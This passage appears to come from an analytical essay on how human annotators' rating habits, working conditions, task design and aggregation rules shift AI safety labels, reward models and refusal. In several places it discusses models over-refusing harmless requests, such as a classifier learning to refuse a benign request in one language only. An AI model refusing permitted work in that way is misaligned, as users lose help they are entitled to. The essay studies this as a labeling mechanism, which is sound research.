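Ethnicity can also be mistaken for location. Chalkidis describes 53% of InstructGPT's labelers as based in Southeast Asia, but in OpenAI's table this is the share who gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian. The table doesn't record where labelers lived. Its list of ethnicities had no South Asian category, so the 53% probably includes the Bangladeshi labelers.

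### How guidelines and screening affect ratings

A pattern that looks like a national response style may come from the job, including its instructions. For one task, OpenAI asked annotators to rate from 1 to 7 how plausibly an output continued a piece of text, and told them to use 7 "pretty liberally". Anyone who did so could have a high extreme index whatever their usual habits. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 2, a rating of 1 covered text that some people might consider toxic, so annotators who expected others to disagree had a good reason to choose the midpoint.

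Instructions can also make the same people more or less severe. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labelers to prioritize helpfulness when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. OpenAI was still considering whether to teach models to refuse some requests, but already warned that the models might learn to refuse innocuous ones.

Anthropic gave its crowdworkers more freedom in 2022 and mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. This kind of freedom leaves more room for personal habits to affect the labels, but neither company published a comparison of the same annotators with and without detailed guidelines.

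Training does not remove all differences between individuals. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, reanalyzed scores that 15 trained raters had given to news summaries for OpenAI. Some raters were consistently harsher or more lenient than others, and one used the middle of the seven-point scale unusually often, a tendency called centrality or midpoint style. The raters judged quality, not harm, and the analysis did not compare countries.

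Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish contrast AI annotators with the large pools of career raters who score educational tests. Testing companies train and calibrate these raters extensively, and some research has found few large differences in how they use the scale. This suggests that training helps raters score consistently, although test scorers also differ from AI annotators in experience and job security.

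Screening selects people who already judge as the developer does. OpenAI's researchers labeled sensitive texts themselves and generally looked for candidates who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. They applied a similar standard to rankings of model outputs. A candidate who considered far more text sensitive than the researchers did would probably have failed. National averages may therefore be a poor guide to the people who pass, and the researchers' own rating habits become the standard. Anthropic favored its most prolific workers in 2022 rather than filtering them by agreement, and this may have selected for speed.

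### Pay, agreement and time pressure

Pressure to agree with colleagues can reduce differences between annotators. In *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety project for African languages, three native speakers of each language labeled items as safe or unsafe and sorted them into categories of harm. Where agreement was low, the organizers told the annotators and asked them to review their work, without saying which items were disputed. Agreement on the safe/unsafe task then became nearly perfect. The project had no comparison group, so the increase could reflect conformity, the correction of real mistakes, or both.

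Pressure to agree with colleagues could encourage annotators to choose the midpoint of a graded scale. Suppose an annotator has no idea which of five ratings a colleague will choose, and the vendor penalizes the distance between their answers. A rating of 3 will be 1.2 points from the colleague's on average, compared with 2 points for a rating of 1 or 5. If the vendor counts only exact matches, the midpoint loses this advantage, and the annotator does best by guessing the most common rating.

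Vendors can put pressure on annotators through pay, targets and access to work. The Kenyan labelers' pay depended partly on performance. Fairwork interviewed 32 current and recent Sama workers, some of whom said that meeting targets and correcting returned tasks could mean unpaid overtime. Sama has since changed its policy to pay for this time, but as of October 2025 it offered no permanent contracts. In the United States, CWA's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists unclear evaluation standards and loss of access to work among data workers' complaints. An annotator who fears losing work and doesn't know how the employer measures quality may choose whichever label seems easiest to defend.

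Sama now calculates daily targets automatically from a team's average performance, to keep them achievable within normal working hours. Fuentes, a Venezuelan annotator, earns between 5 and 25 US cents per task. People paid by the task lose money when they reread a difficult answer, and may instead default to the point on the rating scale they usually choose. These accounts describe targets and pay but do not include the labels needed to check whether either affected ratings.

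### Fatigue and distress

One former content moderator described reading up to 700 violent or sexually explicit texts a day, according to Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes an audit to test whether such strain affects the comparisons used to train reward models. It focuses on an annotator's state (their mood, attention and self-control while working), which can change within a shift, unlike a response style.

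Strain might come from distressing prompts in the comparison task or carry over from earlier safety labeling for the same vendor. If it affects a fraction *f* of the labels and, among those labels, raises the probability of preferring a certain kind of answer by *δ*, the overall probability rises by *f* × *δ*. For example, if *f* is 20% and *δ* is 15 percentage points, an overall probability of 50% would rise to 53%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove this shift.

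Shared conditions also make the labels from a large workforce less informative than they appear. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between labels from the same group. A standard formula divides the number of annotators by 1 + (200 − 1) × 0.1, or 20.9, so their labels carry about as much information as those of 48 independent people. The value of 0.1 is illustrative, since nobody has directly measured this correlation among annotators who compare model outputs.

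The audit checks whether annotators' preferences change during a work session, after periods with many distressing prompts, or across many annotators at once when a vendor changes its rules. It also has to adjust for changes in prompt topics and in the model that wrote the answers. If preferences stay stable after these adjustments, the hypothesis becomes less likely. Outsiders can test the outputs of public models, but following individual annotators over time requires records that companies keep private.

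Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that strained annotators will favor responses that offer immediate emotional support. Models trained on those annotators' labels would then refuse less often on borderline prompts, such as those from users who mention suicidal thoughts. The prediction is based on research into how distressed people seek comfort and has not been tested. The effect could also be the opposite, since an exhausted annotator might just as plausibly prefer a short refusal that takes less time to read.

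Working conditions can also make annotators from different countries appear to have different response styles. If one vendor's Kenyan office sets a faster pace than another vendor's Philippine office, their ratings could differ even if Kenyans and Filipinos have the same response styles. A similar problem can arise in published datasets. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) collected data through vendor-hired raters in India and Singapore, but through volunteer research teams in South Korea, Taiwan, Pakistan and Bangladesh. A difference between the Indian and Korean data could therefore reflect how the contributors were recruited.

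### English as a second language

About 96% of InstructGPT's data was in English, and OpenAI thought the true share might be 99% or more. Only four of the 18 labelers who gave a nationality were American or Canadian, so many of the others probably worked in a second language. The evidence linking weaker English to midpoint answers comes from questionnaires, not harm ratings.

*SEA-Guard* tested its annotators' English and their understanding of safety texts, and *SEA-SafeguardBench* recruited from a university that requires a strong English score for admission. These requirements may have reduced the use of the midpoint by excluding the people most likely to choose it because they were unsure of the language.

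### How much training still depends on human ratings

Models now produce much of the feedback that annotators once provided. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic writes down principles and has a model judge or revise answers according to them. Relying on documents from Meta and Alibaba, Chalkidis concludes that models now generate most of the data used for this stage of training. In the most recent documents in the survey, OpenAI and Anthropic do not explain how they use human feedback in training, though Anthropic says that data workers still choose between outputs and test models for safety problems.

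Human ratings can have more influence than their number suggests. For Pluralis, three people familiar with the local language and culture rated a sample of model responses, and Parrish and colleagues used these ratings to train and test an automated judge. Developers can use such a judge to rate many more responses than people could. If the human ratings reflect a response style, the judge may learn it and repeat it across those responses, in addition to any rating habits of its own.

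Human ratings were therefore still used in safety work in 2026, but it is unclear how much of safety training relied on them. Chalkidis's survey ends in August 2025 and has no separate figure for safety labels.

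## How a response style changes a safety label

A response style can affect safety training only by changing the labels, however much of that training still relies on human ratings. Surveys measure how often people choose each point on a scale, but not how many safety labels a response style would change. A simple statistical model gives a rough estimate of that number.

### The threshold model

The model places each response on a line according to its latent harm, with more harmful responses further to the right. An annotator perceives this latent harm plus some noise, the random variation that would lead the same person to judge the same response slightly differently on another day. The annotator then compares this impression with a set of thresholds, which *Ordinal Modeling* calls cut points. A 0–4 scale has four cut points, so an impression below the first gets a 0, one between the first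 and second gets a 1, and so on up to 4.

People can have different thresholds. Johnson (2003), in *On the Use of Heterogeneous Thresholds Ordinal Regression Models*, used these differences to represent extreme response style, and showed with a simulation and two examples that ignoring them can distort statistical conclusions. An extreme style pulls the thresholds together, so only a narrow range of impressions gets a middle rating. A midpoint style pushes the inner thresholds apart, so the annotator gives a 2 to a wide range of impressions. Acquiescence shifts all the thresholds so that the annotator agrees more easily.

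Three hypothetical annotators perceive harm in the same way but have different thresholds. The noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and latent harm uses the same units, with 0 at the center of each annotator's scale. The chance that a response with latent harm *h* gets a rating of at least *k* is Φ(*h* − *t*), where *t* is the annotator's threshold for rating *k* and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The neutral annotator's threshold for a 3 is 0.5, so the chance that a response with latent harm 0.8 gets a 3 or 4 is Φ(0.3), or 62%.

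The table gives the chance of each rating for this response.

| Annotator | Thresholds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 1% | 9% | 29% | 38% | 24% | 62% |
| Extreme | −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 8% | 8% | 12% | 15% | 58% | 73% |
| Midpoint | −2.0, −1.2, 1.2, 2.0 | 0% | 2% | 63% | 23% | 12% | 34% |

If the developer counts a 3 or 4 as "unsafe", the neutral and extreme annotators will usually rate the response unsafe and the midpoint annotator usually won't, even though all three perceive the same harm. The extreme annotator is also more likely than the others to give the response a 0, because an extreme style pushes ratings toward both ends of the scale.

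For a milder response with latent harm −0.8, the chance of a 3 or 4 is 10% for the neutral annotator, 16% for the extreme one and 2% for the midpoint one.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish summarize a rater's thresholds by their standard deviation, and a large value indicates a preference for the middle of the scale. In the example, the standard deviation is 1.12 for the neutral annotator, 0.45 for the one who favors the extremes and 1.65 for the one who favors the midpoint. The trained rater in their data who favored the middle had very large standard deviations for many of the summarization systems, although some of these estimates came from few ratings.

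Experts also use different thresholds when they rate harm. For *VetScore*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) recruited 18 veterinary students, graduates and practitioners from seven countries to check claims written by language models. Fifteen of them rated, from 1 to 5, how much harm could result if a claim was wrong and a vet acted on it. The guidelines gave examples for every score, such as a drug dose for a 5 and the name of a statistical test for a 1. Even so, agreement was only 0.467, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The estimated thresholds differed substantially between annotators, but each person applied their own fairly consistently, so the researchers attribute much of the disagreement to different uses of the scale. They did not compare annotators by country.

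The example assumes that everyone perceives harm in the same way, but real annotators may not. Mishra and colleagues allow for this by giving each rater a separate function that converts an item's true severity into the severity the rater perceives. Ratings alone may not be enough to tell a difference in perception from a difference in response style. The extreme annotator's thresholds are exactly 0.4 times the neutral annotator's, so someone with neutral thresholds whose impressions, including noise, were 2.5 times as strong would produce the same ratings.

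### Where the cutoff falls

Response styles matter most for borderline responses. If a response has latent harm 3, each of the three annotators will rate it 3 or 4 at least 96% of the time. The majority of a large group will almost always call a response unsafe if its latent harm is well above the group's threshold for a rating of 3. That threshold is 0.2 for extreme annotators, 0.5 for neutral ones and 1.2 for midpoint ones, so large groups of different styles should disagree mainly about responses between 0.2 and 1.2. Response styles could therefore change many labels in a dataset of mostly ambiguous requests, but would change few in a dataset of obvious weapons and recipe requests.

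The developer's choice of cutoff can even reverse the direction of the effect. A cautious developer might treat every rating above 0 as unsafe. For the milder response, with latent harm −0.8, the chance of an unsafe label is then 76% for the neutral annotator, 42% for the extreme one and 88% for the midpoint one. The extreme annotator was the most likely to call this response unsafe when the cutoff was 3, and is now the least likely. To predict whether a workforce with an extreme style will produce stricter labels, one therefore also has to know how the developer converts ratings into labels.

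Rossi, Gilula and Allenby's *Overcoming scale usage heterogeneity* describes another common pattern, in which people use only the upper or lower end of a scale. In the threshold model, all their thresholds have moved in the same direction. On a harm scale, this shift makes an annotator severe or lenient, which raises or lowers the number of unsafe labels wherever the cutoff lies.

### How the wording changes the effect of acquiescence

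Suppose annotators rate their agreement with "this response is harmful" from 0 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), and the developer counts a 3 or 4 as unsafe. An acquiescent annotator agrees more readily because their thresholds are 0.4 lower than a neutral annotator's.

If the statement is "this response is safe", the annotator judges safety instead of harm, so the latent value changes sign, and a 0 or 1 counts as unsafe. The acquiescent annotator still agrees more readily, but agreement now means the response is safe.

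| Statement | Latent harm | Neutral: unsafe | Acquiescent: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This response is harmful" | 0.8 | 62% | 76% |
| "This response is safe" | 0.8 | 62% | 46% |
| "This response is harmful" | −0.8 | 10% | 18% |
| "This response is safe" | −0.8 | 10% | 4% |

Changing the wording makes the acquiescent annotator 30 percentage points less likely to label the more harmful response unsafe, which is enough to reverse a majority vote among such annotators. The change makes no difference to the neutral annotator. It would not affect the extreme and midpoint annotators either, because their thresholds are symmetrical.

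A developer could present half the responses with one statement and half with the other. On average, the acquiescent annotator would then label 61% of responses with latent harm 0.8 as unsafe, almost the same as the neutral annotator's 62%. However, this average would hide errors in individual labels, because the acquiescent annotator would give too many unsafe labels under one wording and too few under the other. Presenting both statements with the same response and combining the answers avoids most of this problem but doubles the work.

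The shift of 0.4 is invented, and none of the studies of annotation formats discussed below tested a harm statement against its opposite. Survey research gives good reason to expect wording to have some effect. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, cite the finding that people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" or "allow" cigarette advertisements on television. They add that such changes affect answers to opinion questions more than answers to factual ones. Acquiescence may not be the only cause, since "forbid" is also a stronger word than "not allow".

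### Combining several annotators

Developers often collect several labels for each item and combine them. *Peering Through Preferences* averaged three people's ratings and rounded the result. For comparisons, it took a majority vote and chose a label at random if all three people disagreed.

The next table applies four rules to three annotators who share a style. The first row for each response shows the expected average rating, and the other rows show the chance of an unsafe label. A rating of 3 or 4 counts as a vote for "unsafe".

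| Latent harm | Rule | Neutral | Extreme | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Average rating | 2.75 | 3.07 | 2.43 |
| 0.8 | At least two of three | 67% | 82% | 27% |
| 0.8 | Any of three | 94% | 98% | 72% |
| 0.8 | All three | 24% | 38% | 4% |
| −0.8 | Average rating | 1.25 | 0.93 | 1.57 |
| −0.8 | At least two of three | 3% | 7% | 0.2% |
| −0.8 | Any of three | 26% | 40% | 7% |
| −0.8 | All three | 0.1% | 0.4% | Under 0.1% |

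After averaging, the two responses are in the right order for every group, but the gap between them is 1.50 points for neutral annotators, 2.13 for extreme ones and 0.87 for midpoint ones. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe this distortion, in which a preference for the middle of the scale hides real differences and a preference for the ends exaggerates them.

Average ratings can rank responses in the wrong order when different groups rate different responses. Three extreme annotators would give a response with latent harm 0.4 an average of 2.57, while three midpoint annotators would give a response with latent harm 0.8 only 2.43. In a combined dataset, the milder response would appear more harmful. Kartáč and colleagues averaged their experts' yes/no judgments of whether a source supported a claim, but rejected simple averaging for harm ratings because it treats all annotators as equivalent.

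A cutoff can also turn an average rating back into a safe/unsafe label. With a cutoff of 2.5, the neutral and extreme groups would usually label the response with latent harm 0.8 unsafe, while the midpoint group's expected average falls just below the cutoff. A cutoff of 2 would leave all three groups' expected averages on the same side, because their thresholds are symmetrical around the center of the scale. The right cutoff for an average may differ from the one for a single rating. Kartáč and colleagues flagged claims that a language model rated 4 or higher, but for their adjusted human scores they used a cutoff of 3.43, the score at which a rating of 4 or 5 became as likely as a lower one.

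Majority voting makes a label that few annotators choose even less common. On the milder response, it narrows the gap between the extreme and neutral groups from 6 percentage points with single annotators to 4 with three annotators voting. But on the more harmful response, it widens the gap between the neutral and midpoint groups from 27 percentage points to 40.

The any-of-three rule suits a developer who worries most about missing harm, but it produces more false alarms. Under this rule, three extreme annotators give the milder response an unsafe label 40% of the time, compared with 16% for one extreme annotator alone. If the response is acceptable, each of these labels is an error. Three midpoint annotators give it an unsafe label only 7% of the time, so the same rule could produce nearly six times as many unsafe labels in one office as in another.

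Requiring all three annotators to agree before marking a response unsafe nearly eliminates false alarms, but misses most of the borderline harm. Another version of consensus keeps only the responses on which all three annotators agree, whether they label them safe or unsafe. This can make a shared style more influential, even though it appears to remove unreliable labels, because each group's remaining labels are more lopsided than its original ones. For example, if a dataset contains many responses with latent harm 0.8, midpoint annotators would agree on about 32% of them and label 87% of those safe. Extreme annotators would agree on about 40% and label 95% of those unsafe.

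As with national averages, hiring more annotators with the same style cancels out their individual noise but not the style. For the response with latent harm 0.8, increasing the number of neutral annotators from 3 to 25 raises the chance that the majority calls it unsafe from 67% to 89%. For midpoint annotators, the same increase lowers the chance from 27% to 5%, so the larger midpoint group is more consistent but disagrees more often with a neutral group of the same size.

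Mixing response styles can keep the majority label fairly close to the one neutral annotators would give, because the extreme and midpoint styles push it in opposite directions. A group with one neutral, one extreme and one midpoint annotator would call the response unsafe by majority 60% of the time, compared with 67% for three neutral annotators. Adding annotators from another country would help little if they had similar thresholds.

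### Ratings and comparisons

In the threshold model, response style doesn't affect a forced choice between two responses. The annotator picks the one that seems less harmful, without applying the scale's thresholds. If the responses have latent harm 0 and 0.8 and the noise is independent, the annotator picks the milder one 71% of the time.

Separate ratings of the same two responses would depend heavily on style. The midpoint annotator would rate them equally 51% of the time, versus 24% for the neutral annotator and 23% for the extreme one. A developer who turns ratings into preferences would therefore get far more ties from midpoint annotators. Allowing "about the same" as an answer when annotators compare the responses directly could bring back some of this variation between styles, because annotators would then have to decide how far apart the responses must be before choosing one.

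People answer differently in the two formats. *Peering Through Preferences* compared human ratings on a 1–7 scale with separately collected choices for 500 pairs of responses. The two formats gave the same result, including ties, for only 40.6% of pairs. In most of the disagreements, one format gave a tie and the other a winner (45% of all pairs). Only 14.2% of pairs had opposite winners. Ties were more common in the ratings (40.8%) than in the choices (30.9%), as expected if a scale hides small differences.

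Some of that disagreement could have come from different people doing the two tasks. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) avoided this problem by having the same people do both. Thirty-three computer science students rated individual responses from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the same responses in pairs. The 720 pairs came from Anthropic's feedback data, half of them from its "harmless" part. The students' ratings and choices matched exactly for 60% of pairs. Counting a tie as compatible with either winner raised the figure to 88%. In the other 12% or so of judgments, the ratings favored one response and the choice favored the other.

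Students agreed with their own judgments in the other format 60% of the time, about as often as two students who both made comparisons agreed with each other (59%). Some of the mismatches between formats are not caused by the format, since people also change their minds when they repeat the same task. The two formats also produced large disagreements on mostly different pairs, with an overlap of only 0.25 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). A developer who discards disputed pairs would therefore discard mostly different ones depending on the format.

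Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that choices were more reliable than ratings. Chance-corrected agreement between annotators was 0.40 for choices and 0.38 for preferences derived from ratings. Choices avoid disagreement over rating thresholds, but annotators can still differ about what makes a response better. The study's instructions deliberately left "quality" open to interpretation.

A choice may also reflect something other than harm. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu et al., 2026) collected 26,804 choices between medical answers from at least 736 clinicians in more than 28 countries. The clinicians also rated the answers from −2 to +2 on criteria that included harmlessness and accuracy. Among choices with the necessary ratings, clinicians rated the preferred answer no more harmless than the other in 46.0% of cases, including 4.0% in which they rated it less harmless.

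The 46.0% includes the 4.0%, so the remaining 42% were ties. Some answers may have been equally safe, and some clinicians may have used too little of the scale to show a difference. Elhassan and colleagues emphasize a third possibility, that clinicians preferred answers for other reasons. In their analysis, surface features such as length and clarity explained slightly more of the choices than the ratings of accuracy and harmlessness did. Switching from ratings to comparisons can reduce the influence of response styles, but it can also mean measuring which answer people like instead of how harmful the answers are.

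### Screen layout and scale length

Even without a graded scale, small changes to a task can alter the labels. Kern and colleagues randomly assigned 917 annotators in the United States to one of five screen layouts for labeling 3,000 tweets. Each tweet got three labels in every layout. When annotators could mark hate speech, offensive language or neither on one screen, 26.8% of their labels identified hate speech. The figure was 33.5% when annotators checked all their tweets for hate speech before checking any for offensive language. The share of labels identifying offensive language ranged from 51.6% to 59.0% across layouts.

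The most common label among three annotators also varied between layouts. For hate speech, agreement between layouts on this label ranged from 0.48 to 0.60, where 1 is perfect. Different people worked on each layout, so some of this disagreement would have occurred without any change in design. Assignment was random, however, so the results are still good evidence that layout affected the overall rates. All the annotators were in the United States, so the results also show that two batches of labels can differ noticeably without any difference in nationality. Differences in annotation software, like differences in working conditions, could therefore be mistaken for national response styles.

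The order of the questions can also affect the label. Kern and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which annotators found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when they were asked about it first and 39.3% when they were asked about it second. An annotator who has already marked a tweet as offensive may feel less need to mark it as hateful too.

The length of a graded scale affects how closely people's scores agree with those of language models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came from six tests, including one of toxic language and one of moral choices. Both groups' average scores were highly reliable on every scale. Agreement between the two groups was lower, and it was highest on the 0–5 scale and lowest on 0–10.

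High agreement within a group doesn't guarantee agreement with another group. A vendor can report excellent reliability from a team that shares unusual thresholds, because reliability is usually measured only within the team. Li and colleagues let people use fractions, so their study tested the scale's numerical range more than the number of available answers. A five-point harm scale without fractions could produce different results.

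Even with only two categories, each annotator needs a threshold for "unsafe". Binary labels also record less detail, which can affect training. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), training on five-point toxicity ratings reduced a model's toxicity more than training on binary ones did.

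## How labels shape the reward model and refusal

How much of a distorted label reaches the model depends on whether the developer trains on scores, safe/unsafe labels or comparisons.

### Reward models fitted to scores

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict the helpfulness ratings that annotators gave each response on a five-point scale. Training reduces the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings, which is smallest when the model predicts the average rating.

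An annotator's offset is the constant they add to every rating, and their slope is the factor by which they stretch or compress differences between responses. If annotators rate randomly chosen responses, the reward model learns their average offset and average slope. Three annotators might have offsets of 15, 0 and −3 and slopes of 0.5, 1 and 0.9, so their average offset is 4 and their average slope is 0.8. On a 0–100 scale, a response worth 50 gets a predicted score of 0.8 × 50 + 4 = 44, and one worth 70 gets 60. The predicted scores keep the two responses in the right order but shrink the gap between them from 20 points to 16.

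Raj (2026) warns in *PEBS* that a pooled model of this kind fits an average rater who may resemble no real annotator. Raj estimated an offset and a slope for each of 1,394 participants in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored their own chatbot conversations from 0 to 100. The participants' region did not significantly explain either. Of six characteristics, including education and fluency in English, only gender had a significant link with the offset, and it explained less than 2% of the variation. In PRISM, then, a pooled model mostly averages over individual habits. But people chose their own topics, so an offset may partly reflect what they talked about.

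An average offset matters when the developer compares a score with a fixed number, but not when training compares responses to the same prompt, because it shifts all their scores equally. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* trains a model to explore harmful interpretations in its reasoning and then give a safe answer. A moderation classifier scores both parts for harm from 0 to 1. The answer's reward is 1 minus its harm score, and the reasoning's reward is its harm score, capped at 0.3. If the classifier's scores were 0.1 too high, every answer's reward would fall by 0.1 and the ranking of answers would stay the same, but the reasoning would reach the cap at a true harm score of 0.2.

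### Safety classifiers and the cutoff

A classifier trained on safe/unsafe labels learns what share of its annotators would call a response unsafe, so it also learns the threshold they apply. In the earlier threshold example, where a rating of 3 or 4 counts as unsafe, a classifier trained on labels from extreme or neutral annotators would flag a response with latent harm 0.8, but one trained on labels from midpoint annotators would not.

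*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared two widely used toxicity classifiers with new human ratings of 521 sentences, 15 per sentence. On a 1–7 scale, Perspective API scored the sentences 0.82 points lower than people did on average, and Detoxify 1.03 points lower. Both classifiers had learned from other people's labels, so some of the gap could arise because those people had a different cutoff for toxicity. But the comparison also converts a probability into a rating, and a sentence that is certainly toxic may be only mildly toxic.

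A developer may also use safety labels to sort prompts before training. *Competing Rewards* uses only the safety reward for prompts in its harmful set and only a helpfulness reward for those in its harmless set. If severe annotators had put "How to kill a python process" in the harmful set, the reward would not have favored helping, because an explanation and a refusal are both harmless and would both have scored close to 1.

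### Why comparisons preserve the order

In the Bradley–Terry model, if *d* is response A's score minus response B's score, the probability that an annotator prefers A is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that adding the same amount to both scores therefore leaves every probability unchanged, even if that amount varies by prompt.

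Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive this formula from the following assumptions. Each response has a fixed true value, an annotator adds a personal bias to each one, and the annotator picks the response with the higher total. The difference between the two biases varies randomly around zero. A habit of using the ends of the scale does not violate this last assumption, but a dislike of refusals shared by a whole workforce does, because the difference no longer centers on zero.

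Response styles don't change which response is preferred if the same annotator judges both responses, A and B. Let *f* be the function that turns the annotator's impression of a response into a score. It may add 15 points, halve distances from the middle of the scale or push scores toward the ends. As long as *f* always increases, *f*(A) is greater than *f*(B) exactly when A seemed better than B. The recorded choice is therefore the same as it would have been without the distortion, and so is a reward model trained on such choices.

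Rescaling the reward model's scores afterward also preserves the order of the answers. When Raj rescaled the scores separately for each PRISM participant, they still predicted 68.34% of comparisons correctly, the same share as before. A developer needs only the order to pick the best of several answers, as Sun and colleagues argue. Training the main model usually requires more, because common methods also use the size of the gap between scores.

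Comparisons can also be biased by the order of the responses. Annotators in *HelpSteer2-Preference* favored the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, although stronger models may have written more of the second responses. If refusals appear equally often in each position, any position bias should mostly cancel out.

### Losses that use stated strength

The protection weakens when annotators also rate how much better one response is. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues tested two ways of using these ratings, which were 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". One multiplies a comparison's weight in training by the rating, and the other trains the reward model to separate the two responses' scores by at least that number. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two responses, the weighted version scored 92.7 while the margin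 version and the ordinary one both scored 91.5, so developers have a good reason to use the ratings.

The problem arises when groups with different styles disagree. If half the annotators say a refusal is "much better" and the other half say the helpful answer is "slightly better", ordinary Bradley–Terry training would give both responses the same score. With a weight of 3 for "much better" and 1 for "slightly better", the best fit gives the refusal a 75% chance of winning, and the margin method gives it 73%. If the groups feel equally strongly and differ only in how readily they say "much", this difference in style has turned an even split into a clear preference for refusing.

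Stated strength may still partly reflect how firm a preference is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They chose the same response again in 73.9% of the comparisons they had first marked "much better" and 58.6% of those marked "slightly better". With so few comparisons, chance could explain the difference. The comparisons were also about how an assistant should use personal memories, so the result may not hold for harmful requests.

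### Ties

When annotators often answer "about the same", the effect on the reward model depends on what the developer does with ties. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, studied the effect of forcing a choice. They used an extension of the Bradley–Terry model with a parameter θ, which is 1 if the annotator never sees a tie and grows as ties become more common. They assumed that annotators forced to choose between tied responses pick at random. These random choices pull the learned scores together.

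Dropping ties has the opposite effect under the same model because the remaining choices are more one-sided. The table shows what ordinary Bradley–Terry training would learn if the true gap between two responses were 1.

| Annotator | Chance of a tie | Learned gap, choice forced | Learned gap, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| θ = 2 | 27% | 0.90 | 1.31 |
| θ = 3 | 42% | 0.77 | 1.47 |

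When annotators must choose between two equally rated responses, their picks are probably not all random. Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* could not choose a tie, yet they showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases where the two responses had equal helpfulness ratings. A forced choice can therefore reveal differences that a five-point scale does not capture.

Ties can still occur without a tie option. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues averaged several annotators' preferences and rounded the result. They excluded the 22% of samples that rounded to zero because they considered such averages unreliable.

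Dropping ties also changes how much each annotator contributes to the training data. In the earlier example, the midpoint annotator's separate ratings of the same two responses tied 51% of the time, compared with 24% for the neutral annotator. If each rated 1,000 such pairs and the developer dropped the ties, 490 pairs would remain from the midpoint annotator and 760 from the neutral one. The midpoint annotator's share of the data would fall from 50% to 39%.

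Developers can keep ties instead. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) does this for a method that trains the main model directly on comparisons. It trains the model to give tied responses similar scores. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) treats a tie as one level of a graded preference but warns against relying too heavily on ties. A reward model trained only on ties could fit the data by giving every response the same score.

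### Pairs built from different annotators' scores

A developer who has only individual ratings can build comparisons by treating the higher-rated response as the winner. If different people rated the two responses, the higher-rated one may not be the better one.

Suppose that, on a 0–100 scale, refusing a harmless request is worth 50 and answering it helpfully is worth 70. The first annotator adds 15 points to every rating and gives the refusal 65. The second halves every rating's distance from 50 and gives the helpful answer 60. These ratings train the reward model to prefer the refusal, although both annotators would have rated the helpful answer higher if they had rated both responses (85 to 65 for the first annotator and 60 to 50 for the second).

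Neither distortion alone is large enough to make the helpful answer score lower. It would still score higher, 70 to 65, with only the added 15 points, and 60 to 50 with only the halved distances.

If the annotators swapped responses, the refusal would get 50 and the helpful answer 85. Random assignment would produce each version half the time, so the helpful answer would win half the pairs. A Bradley–Terry model trained on those pairs would learn no preference between the two responses. A model fitted to the scores would do better, because the helpful answer would average 72.5 and the refusal 57.5. Recording only the winner discards the margins, which are 35 points when the helpful answer wins and 5 when it loses.

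Even one person's scores can vary by this much. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found cases in both PRISM and the harm-rating dataset PluriHarms where the same annotator scored very similar items at least 15 points apart. A reversed pair therefore does not prove that two annotators have different styles.

Converting ratings into comparisons can work poorly even when the same annotators rated both responses. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found in early experiments that comparisons derived from ratings trained weaker reward models than comparisons collected directly. They suggest that two responses can both deserve a rating of 3 even if one is better.

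### Confounding by assignment

The reward model may also mistake a group's rating habits for a property of the material it rated. If pool *c* of annotators labels a share *P(c|x)* of items like *x* and adds an offset *b_c*, the expected label is:

expected label = true value + Σ *P(c|x)* × *b_c*

In a hypothetical example, one pool of annotators rates harm 10 points too high on a scale from 0 to 100, and another rates it 5 points too low. The first pool rates 90% of the Hindi prompts and 10% of the English ones, and the second rates the rest. Hindi ratings are then 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5 points too high on average, and English ratings are 3.5 points too low. If the developer treats anything above 50 as harmful, a request with a true harm of 45 would average 53.5 in Hindi and 41.5 in English, so a model that follows the cutoff would refuse it only in Hindi. If each prompt were equally likely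 to go to either pool, ratings in both languages would average 2.5 points too high.

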